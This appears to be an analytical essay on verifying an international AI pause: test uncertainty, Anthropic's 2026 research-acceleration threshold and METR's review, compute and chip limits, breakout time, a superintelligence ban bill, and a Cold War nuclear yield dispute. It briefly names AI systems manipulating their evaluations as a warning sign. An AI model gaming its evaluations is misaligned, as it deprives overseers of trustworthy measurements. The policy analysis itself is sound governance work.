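Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that the tests can establish little. Small changes in how a tester phrases the questions can change a model's score a lot, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. They quote the UK institute's view that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A high score is also weak evidence that a system is dangerous. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model may answer biology questions well and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. He suggests working backwards from a test that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised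 trial of whether non-experts could build one with the model's help.

Because these tests are so uncertain, it matters a lot who has the burden of proof, and the proposed treaty is ambiguous about that. In one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the next, states must pause the model if the institutes determine that it does. But after months of testing, an institute may well be neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous. Under the first sentence, the developer has not yet met the requirement, while under the second it can keep training. Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that would resolve this by requiring developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety, which would make a pause the default and each model that goes ahead an exception.

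### Warning signs short of the danger

All these tests detect a capability only once a model has it. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) suggests that may be too late. She worked for years on international rules against money laundering, where countries cooperate without much trust. She proposes that the United States and China agree on early warning signs and slow or stop development before the dangerous capability arrives.

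Her candidates include rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations, and sharp advances towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. She would also watch for unusual increases in computing use and for practices that make it harder for humans to see what the systems are doing. When the agreed signs show that safeguards can't keep up with the approaching danger, specified development steps slow or stop.

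Wagman considers this more realistic than a permanent speed limit because the two governments need to agree only about catastrophes that neither wants. That plausibly explains why they might sign. But the starting conditions on the list are standards, with no numbers attached to "rapid", "sharp" or "unusual". The final condition compares the speed of capabilities with the speed of safeguards, which have no common unit. Negotiators would have to turn at least some of these standards into measurements.

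In 2026 Anthropic and its outside reviewers tried to measure one of her signs, how much AI was speeding up AI research, to see whether the company had crossed a threshold it had set for itself.

### A threshold in practice: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety commitments that the company wrote for itself, has a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains it, the version in force since July has two parts:

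- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

No agreement between states depends on this threshold, but it specifies much of what a treaty drafter would want, including a number, a baseline and a cause.

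The evidence was in dispute before the threshold took this form. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, which had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. For instance, a staff survey had too small a sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked a large speed-up before full automation. Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), lists an updated threshold among the changes to the policy. A company can revise its own threshold between reports, but a party to a treaty would normally need the other parties' consent to change one.

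In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because the models were starting to do too well on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in a private version, which METR had read, was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

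In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed over a difference of 0.03 and how to describe it.

METR published that review on 5 November together with a larger study. Its staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees, but had not tried the unreleased models themselves. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised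 them.

Other measures gave very different results. The table includes one from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who used the growth in Anthropic's code to estimate how much more each researcher was getting done.

| What someone measured | Speed-up | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, spring 2026 against 2021–2024 (Kwa) | 8 times | Coding is only part of research |
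| Staff's own sense of their productivity in October (Brinsa) | About 12 times | An informal poll by emoji |
| Growth in a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models (Bot Mutiny) | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The interval leaves out some choices in the analysis |
| The same score under other analysis choices (Bot Mutiny) | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Most of these choices fit the data about equally well |
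| The same score, with all developers' models included (Bot Mutiny) | 1.4 times | Anthropic's earlier progress may be understated |

The first two rows are far above two because they measure people rather than models. A researcher who writes code ten times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. If a condition were worded only as "AI makes research twice as fast", parties could dispute which row applied. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress in capabilities, which rules out the first two rows but leaves the other three.

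Even with the central benchmark estimate, the decision depends on the standard of proof. If the 1.5 to 2.8 interval is read loosely as a spread of probabilities around 1.9, there is a roughly 40% chance that the true speed-up is at least two. A judge would find that the condition plausibly holds, but not that it more likely holds than not. If the developer had to show with 95% confidence that the speed-up was still below two, the judge would start the pause.

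The baseline also matters. Brinsa notes that a fairly slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that rate may differ from the average over METR's comparison period.

Whether a condition is met can also depend on what counts as evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the benchmark estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once METR included Anthropic's unreleased models. A judge who could see only public models would have put Anthropic further below the threshold.

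METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. This is a problem for a treaty, because the best evidence that AI is accelerating research may also show others how to accelerate it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. If the Chinese government were asked to stop its own laboratories because of such a report, it would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the key evidence.

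The second part of the threshold, on the cause, is harder still. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively put about 80% of the current acceleration down to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He separates the computation that trains finished models from the computation that researchers use for experiments, and uses a model in which

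software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

If AI sped up progress only by adding labour, doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labour, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. Doubling both labour and computation would also double progress, but nearly half of the gain would then come from computation. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting that extra computing power brings AI's share below half.

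Even if he is right, the verdict could stand, because the threshold requires only that the speed-up be "plausibly" due to AI and sets no minimum for AI's share. People could also disagree about whether to attribute the speed-up to AI or to the extra computation if the company bought that computation because AI had made its researchers faster.

Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, wrote that as she read the threshold, the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

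Cotra and Anthropic agreed within a week that the threshold had been met, but she thought the acceleration had already happened, while the company relied on what it expected to happen. The policy did not specify which basis counted, and Anthropic, which had written the policy and held the evidence, made the decision. Between rival states, that arrangement would let the country nearest to danger decide whether the pause had started. A treaty using the same words would need to name a judge other than the developer and say whether that judge may rely on unreleased models, confidential data and forecasts.

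### Starting too early and starting too late

A pause can start too early, before there is any danger, or too late, after a dangerous system exists. If it starts too early, the parties lose some progress unnecessarily and may be slower to stop next time. Moving the threshold for starting a pause reduces one of these errors but increases the other.

How far to move it depends on how bad each error is. Let p be the probability that the dangerous period has begun, E the cost of starting too early and L the cost of starting too late. Pausing risks an expected loss of (1 − p) × E, and carrying on risks p × L. Pausing is the better choice when

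p > E ÷ (E + L)

If starting too late is nine times as bad as starting too early, the parties should pause once the danger is more than 10% likely. If the two errors are equally bad, they should wait until it is more than 50% likely. Two governments that agree the probability is 40% could therefore still disagree about whether to stop. A short pause does less harm if it starts too early, so the panel in Forethought's one-month pause can act on weaker evidence than a council starting an open-ended halt.

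The words "observed or expected" allow a pause to start earlier. If the threshold said only "observed", someone would first have to collect enough data to show that a trend had changed. In November 2026, METR published a benchmark estimate of an acceleration that began around October 2025. By that estimate, Anthropic's models made about two years of progress at the old rate in the year after the acceleration began, so the parties lose more by waiting for proof when an acceleration is real.

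Adding "or expected" to a condition that requires an observed acceleration lets a forecast start the pause as well. Suppose the observation test misses a real acceleration 30% of the time, the forecast misses it 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both then miss it only 6% of the time, but false alarms become more common. If observation gives a false alarm in 5% of cases and the forecast in 15%, at least one of them does so in about 19%. The addition is worthwhile if a late start is much worse than an early one.

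Relying on forecasts can also delay a pause. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A treaty panel that relied on those forecasts would not have started a pause, and would have needed the observation test to detect the acceleration.

Between states, the bigger problem is that a forecast is hard to refute. A government that is behind can always say it expects its rival to reach the threshold soon. The treaty would have to specify whose expectation counts, how likely the event must be and how soon, because someone who thinks AI will eventually double the pace of research already "expects" it. Drafters could also require extra inspections and a delay to new training runs when an acceleration is expected, and a full pause only when one is observed.

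### The incentive to score low

If a high score on a test starts a pause, the developer has a reason to want a low one. Without falsifying anything, it can test late, use tests that are easy to defend but miss the worrying abilities, or make little effort to draw out what the model can do. It can also withhold the results that matter most and give a respectable commercial reason. Scholefield and colleagues note the conflict of interest when developers test their own products, which is why the researchers they review recommend outside testers. But some developers say they know best how to get the strongest performance out of their own models, so an outsider may understate a danger by accident.

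A government that wants its companies to stay ahead shares their interest in a low score. A government whose companies are behind has an interest in a high score, since a pause would stop the leader. Under the scheme in *Coordinated pausing*, that government could gain even from finding a dangerous capability in one of its own country's models, if the leader's models counted as similar.

Honest measurement also gets harder as AI improves, which can hide deliberate underperformance. Anthropic's tests began to saturate as the company approached its threshold. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated speed-up too low. An AI developer with weak results could blame problems like these, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether the explanation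 was true.

The parties could agree in advance to treat a withheld result as a sign that the condition for a pause may have been met, so that developers gain less by hiding results. They would need an exception for real trade secrets, because otherwise developers would risk starting a pause by protecting them. The exception might let a few inspectors see the secrets in confidence.

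## Setting the limit that applies during a pause

Once a pause has started, developers need to know exactly what they may no longer do. The MIRI draft relies mainly on four numbers.

| Size | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may carry out the training run |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may give an existing model this much further training |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | The state must report the run in advance and get written approval |
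| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

By the rule of thumb given earlier, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 5.6 trillion tokens, and 10^22 is enough for 7 billion parameters and 240 billion tokens. In a post explaining the numbers, MIRI estimated that a run at the higher limit would cost around a million dollars. The ban would therefore affect small companies and university groups as well as the big laboratories.

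For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the state must give the agreement's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying capabilities.

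### Why MIRI chose these numbers

MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently forecast them from the size of a training run. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the computation used in training and how well a model predicts text. But a text-prediction score doesn't show whether a model can design a weapon or run a research project. To forecast that, someone would have to link the score to test results, and those results to what the model can do in the real world. Scaling laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

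Nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so MIRI compares setting the limit to driving through fog towards a cliff, when the right response is to brake hard. That is a reason for a low limit, but not for 10^24 FLOP in particular. Scher and colleagues based that number on experience with existing models, setting it slightly below the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Experience with models of that size is fairly good evidence that training with 10^24 FLOP is safe with the methods of 2025, but weak evidence that larger runs would be dangerous. MIRI thought that the much larger models of the time were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, and set the limit below them partly to allow for better algorithms.

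The reasons for the lower limits are more practical. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. An agreement can't stop people from running these models, but it might stop them from making large improvements, which is the purpose of the 10^23 limit. The 10^22 limit is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. By inspecting training runs above it, the technical body would also see how much algorithms were improving despite the agreement.

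Because existing models stay in use, a low limit also preserves the lead of the country with the strongest models at signature, since no other country may train an equivalent. Beijing might object to this more than to the 10^24 figure itself. The parties could let countries that are behind catch up before stopping, but they would have to exempt the catch-up runs from the limit, and someone would have to judge when the two sides were level.

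### What 16 chips can do

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. Inspectors do not monitor clusters of 16 H100s or fewer, so these clusters need to be too slow to train a model that seriously violates the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Their arithmetic is correct, given their assumptions. They rate an H100 at 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, and they assume it achieves half its peak speed in practice. Sixteen chips therefore perform

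16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, 10^22 operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. These assumptions favour a developer who is cheating. With 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, the same cluster would need 18 days to reach 10^22 and five years to reach 10^24. But some newer chips also handle 4-bit numbers. If developers can train well with 4-bit numbers, a cluster within the limit would reach 10^22 in about four days and 10^24 in about a year.

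Combining clusters is a bigger loophole. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s would have cost about $50 million in 2025. If they could train one model together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 7.3 days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on the same job. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites. Even so, MIRI concedes that the 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

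### Limits in other proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four deal mainly with verification and leave the limit open. The other four, which give numbers, are the MIRI draft and three proposals from 2025: *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table is calculated from the limits, assuming that chips run at 40% of their peak speed.

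| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | H100s needed to reach the ban in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | About 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | About 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 80,000 |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also limit processing speed. Their bans start at 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second (the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s), and they require licences from a hundredth of those speeds. Miotti and colleagues set no numerical threshold for further training of existing models, and instead require a licence for any change that makes a model more capable.

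A reader of MIRI's post pointed out that its ban starts well below the thresholds in existing laws. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models as posing a high systemic risk from 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one above 10^26. Those laws regulate such models but don't ban them. The reader thought legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety, and warned that MIRI's might look extreme by comparison.

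Higher limits are easier to police because a violator needs a larger building. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Data centres this large have rows of cooling towers, which are unusual on a building of that size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

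A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, too small for satellites to find reliably, could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year. It couldn't exceed a 10^27 limit in that time, but it could exceed a 10^24 limit in about three days. Enforcing the lower limit therefore requires knowing where nearly all the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, but that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

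### How a fixed limit drifts

The limit in the MIRI draft may already be out of date. It was meant to be slightly below the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2024. The draft also cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend has continued, matching DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP at the end of 2026, and the limit would permit a better model.

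The earlier calculation of how fast the limit would have to fall also works for other rates. If the computation needed falls by a factor of f each year, then

limit after t years = 10^24 ÷ f^t

years until the limit reaches 10^22 = log 100 ÷ log f

If the limit fell threefold each year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years. By then, someone with 16 undeclared H100s could train a model in a week that was as capable as the best model the original ban allowed.

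The factor of three may be out of date. MIRI wrote that more recent data seem to show a much faster fall, but gave no figure. AI may also be speeding up the search for better algorithms. If AI doubled the pace, two years of progress would fit into one, and the yearly factor would be 3 × 3 = 9.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after three years | Years until the limit reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
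| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6.6 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 |
| 5 times | 8 × 10^21 | 2.9 |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^21 | 2.1 |

Over a long pause, the rate at which training becomes more efficient matters more than the initial limit. The two highest limits are a thousand times the one in the MIRI draft, and 6.3 years of threefold annual efficiency gains would offset that difference. If that trend held, a 10^24 FLOP training run in early 2033 would produce a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today.

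Developers can also improve a model's results without further training by letting it compute for longer before it replies, as they have done since OpenAI's o-series models. A limit on training doesn't count that computation. Scher and colleagues worry that this trend could make the agreement they propose less effective if governments delay it.

More efficient chips let a violator run the same computation in a smaller building with less electricity, although they do not change what 10^24 FLOP can produce. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect any limit to become harder to enforce, even if the parties never lower it.

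### Restricting research to slow the drift

The parties could lower the limit every year, but either country on the MIRI draft's council could block the change. Scher and colleagues therefore also try to slow the drift itself, by restricting four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to evade the limits
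- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would classify this research as controlled or banned. States would monitor controlled research. They could not conduct banned research or allow anyone else to fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

Even a research ban that only slowed algorithmic progress would help. If it halved the pace, the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year instead of three, and the limit would take 8.4 years to reach 10^22. If it stopped nine-tenths of the progress, that would take 42 years. Koopmanschap and Barten leave for future work the question of how much research bans could slow the fall. These estimates also assume a steady rate, which is optimistic, because a single breakthrough could reduce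 the computation needed by as much as several years of steady progress would.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They hope the ban would do little damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be broad within the field. If other approaches to AI, such as copying the structure of the brain, began to look promising, it might have to cover them too. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before it reached the Supreme Court. A ban on AI research would probably do more damage than nuclear secrecy, because a cheaper way to train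 models is useful for almost everything people do with AI.

Enforcement would depend partly on the small number of people who can do the research. Scher and colleagues put that number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to interview them and track where they work. But AI systems now do some of the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing systems were not obviously capable of advancing the field much by themselves. A year later, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

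A government could therefore keep its researchers away from banned topics and have thousands of copies of an existing model work on them, using chips that the agreement allows for ordinary AI services. To prevent this, inspectors would have to check what people use existing models for, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect such checks to be more invasive, and warn that they might become impossible as AI improves.

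### Deriving the limit from breakout time

Drafters could also start from how long it takes to catch and stop a violator. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks the agreement would need to reach a dangerous capability. The agreement is secure if

breakout time > time to detect the violation + time to stop it

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this method. American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb in two to three months, and the negotiators wanted to extend this to at least a year. They limited Iran to about 5,000 working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%. With faster centrifuges, Iran could have produced enough for a bomb in the same time using fewer of them.

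In an AI agreement, this method would limit chips as well as training runs. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and that the parties need six months to discover a secret project and another six to stop it. At 40% of peak speed, about 80,000 H100s would reach 10^27 FLOP in a year, so nobody could be allowed to have that many beyond inspectors' control. If the computation needed fell threefold each year, the permitted number would drop to about 27,000 after one year and 9,000 after two. Satellites could not reliably find a data centre with only 9,000 chips, so discovery would probably take longer than the assumed six months.

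Koopmanschap and Barten's *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026) concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a violation requires more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Deliberate concealment could raise that number, and the researchers can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. However, their estimate depends on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

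A limit that covers only training can also leave a short breakout time. A state could obey the 10^24 ceiling while running existing models on a million H100s. If it then expelled the inspectors, it could complete a 10^27 run in about a month. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They estimate that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend breakout time to a decade or more, but they prefer to keep the benefits of current AI. Their draft instead concentrates the chips in declared facilities, which other states can watch and, if necessary, disable.

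The capability of the best model the agreement permits also affects breakout time, because a violator can use that model to do research. Suppose researchers working without its help would need three years to get from the permitted model to a dangerous one, but the model doubles their speed. The breakout time is then 18 months. If the parties permit a better model, which leaves two years of research and triples the researchers' speed, the breakout time falls to eight months. The parties could compensate by allowing fewer chips.

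An advocate of this method has suggested aiming for a breakout time of two to three years, to allow for mistakes. If the true time is a third of the estimate, a target of three years leaves one year to respond, while a target of one year leaves only four months. In September 2026, the same advocate thought AI was one to two years from improving itself without human help. Meeting the target would therefore require reducing existing AI capabilities, and they suggested destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6. Even then, a violator could start from the best models that anyone can download, which the advocate estimated were six to eight months behind the leaders.

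The comparison with Iran is also imperfect, because physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb requires and how quickly a centrifuge can produce it, while nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI requires. Two governments could therefore agree on a one-year breakout time and derive very different limits from it. They would at least know whether their disagreement was about the danger, the number of hidden chips or the speed of detection. They could also recalculate the limit if someone leaked a better algorithm or released a stronger model.

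### Naming forbidden capabilities

A limit could instead prohibit particular capabilities. It would stay equally strict as training became more efficient, because a system with a forbidden capability would break the rule however little computation it took. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September 2026. The bill would apply only in the United States and has not become law. But according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, it would direct the government to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, so its definitions could become an American negotiating position.

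The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. The pause would last until new federal safety rules are in place, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported when Sanders unveiled the text on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines an AI system as superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, if someone could easily modify it to reach that level, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

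The first definition leaves a lot to judgement, because the summary does not specify which humans or how many tasks. MIRI's narrower definition covers only AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors wouldn't normally need to apply it, because under the MIRI draft, anyone who trains above its limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

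The bill also prohibits systems that might lead to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six. One is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these characteristics, including for use inside a company. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

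Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw systems already in use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they wrote that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the traits the bill forbids. Reason accepts that people could argue over whether Anthropic's doubled rate of progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier.

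The objection is strong if "automate" means doing any substantial part of the work. If it means doing all of it, existing systems probably lack that trait, but the ban would take effect only once AI could replace its own researchers. Drafters could choose a share in between, but it might not separate today's systems from dangerous ones for long. A 25% threshold would have covered Anthropic's systems in August. At the pace that took their share of the work from 1% to 26% in five months, they could pass 50% months later.

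The sponsors might reply that a bill to stop a dangerous technology should also cover systems that could lead to it. But in a treaty, the ban on possession would be a serious obstacle to agreement. Governments would have to give up systems that their companies and armed forces already use, and the country with the most advanced AI would lose the most. The MIRI draft, by contrast, lets people keep using existing models.

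Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, opposes the bill for a different reason in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026). He objects to a permanent ban that the United States would impose on itself alone. He thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and supports a federal AI agency.

In November, Casar proposed a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. When an interviewer asked how it would work, he pointed to the original bill. But Reason notes that the term appears only once in that bill and is not defined.

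A capability limit also depends on tests. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of methods for verifying AI agreements warns that AI is still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test it, and that a developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. If an agreement slowed AI progress, evaluators might catch up. A capability limit could therefore work better several years into a pause than at the beginning.

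The two kinds of limit can also be combined, with computation determining which runs need permission and capabilities determining which of those must stop. The MIRI draft does this for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which the technical body can halt if it sees "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". However, the draft leaves the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex. The annex could list precursor traits, with a test and a threshold for each, so that developers would know before training what would make inspectors stop the run.

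## Measuring a limit: the 150-kiloton nuclear test dispute

Countries could agree on a limit of 10^24 FLOP and still dispute whether one of them had broken it, as happened with a limit on nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 13 kilotons.) American officials accused the Soviet Union of breaking the limit, on and off, for more than a decade. The two governments had agreed on the number but not on how to estimate a test's size from the evidence.

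### How 150 kilotons got into the treaty

Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* that the US and Soviet delegations drafted the treaty with a blank space for the limit, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev were to fill in at their Moscow summit.

According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons, but Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Before the Soviets could answer, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150, because he had learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. American officials thought seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor any of the three levels. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 was chosen mainly because it would disrupt the US weapons programme least.

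Because designers cannot predict exactly how powerful a new bomb will be, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The "whoops" clause, as people called it, covered a bomb that actually exceeded 150 kilotons by accident, but not a 140-kiloton bomb that the other side's instruments measured as 160.

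### From seismic waves to kilotons

The United States had no instruments at the Soviet test sites. It relied on distant stations that recorded P waves, the seismic waves that arrive first. Analysts calculate a magnitude from them:

m = log(A ÷ T) + C

A is the height of the wave in billionths of a metre, T is the length of one cycle in seconds, and C corrects for distance. The logarithm is to base ten, so a wave ten times as high adds one unit of magnitude. A second formula converts magnitude into yield, the energy of the explosion:

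m = a + b × log Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. Seismologists find the constants a and b by plotting the magnitudes of explosions whose yields they already know. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and some French tests in the Sahara. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the official American constants were classified. The Soviet Union therefore could not check the calculation behind an American accusation.

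The constants depend on what lies under the test site. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P waves passing through it. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits P waves well. An explosion of the same yield therefore produces a larger seismic signal at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada.

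Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published constants for both sites:

- Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 × log Y
- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 × log Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.176, so

m = 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 ≈ 6.08

An analyst who reads this magnitude with the Nevada constants gets

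log Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.67

Y ≈ 465 kilotons

A lawful test would appear to be three times the limit. American seismologists had seen this effect long before the treaty. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton bomb under an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits P waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

### Half a correction

The remedy is to subtract a "bias correction" from the magnitude before using the Nevada formula. With the constants above, the right correction at 150 kilotons is 0.40. Because the scale is logarithmic, a correction of only 0.10 less would raise the estimate for the same test to about 200 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment put the offset between the sites at 0.3 to 0.4.

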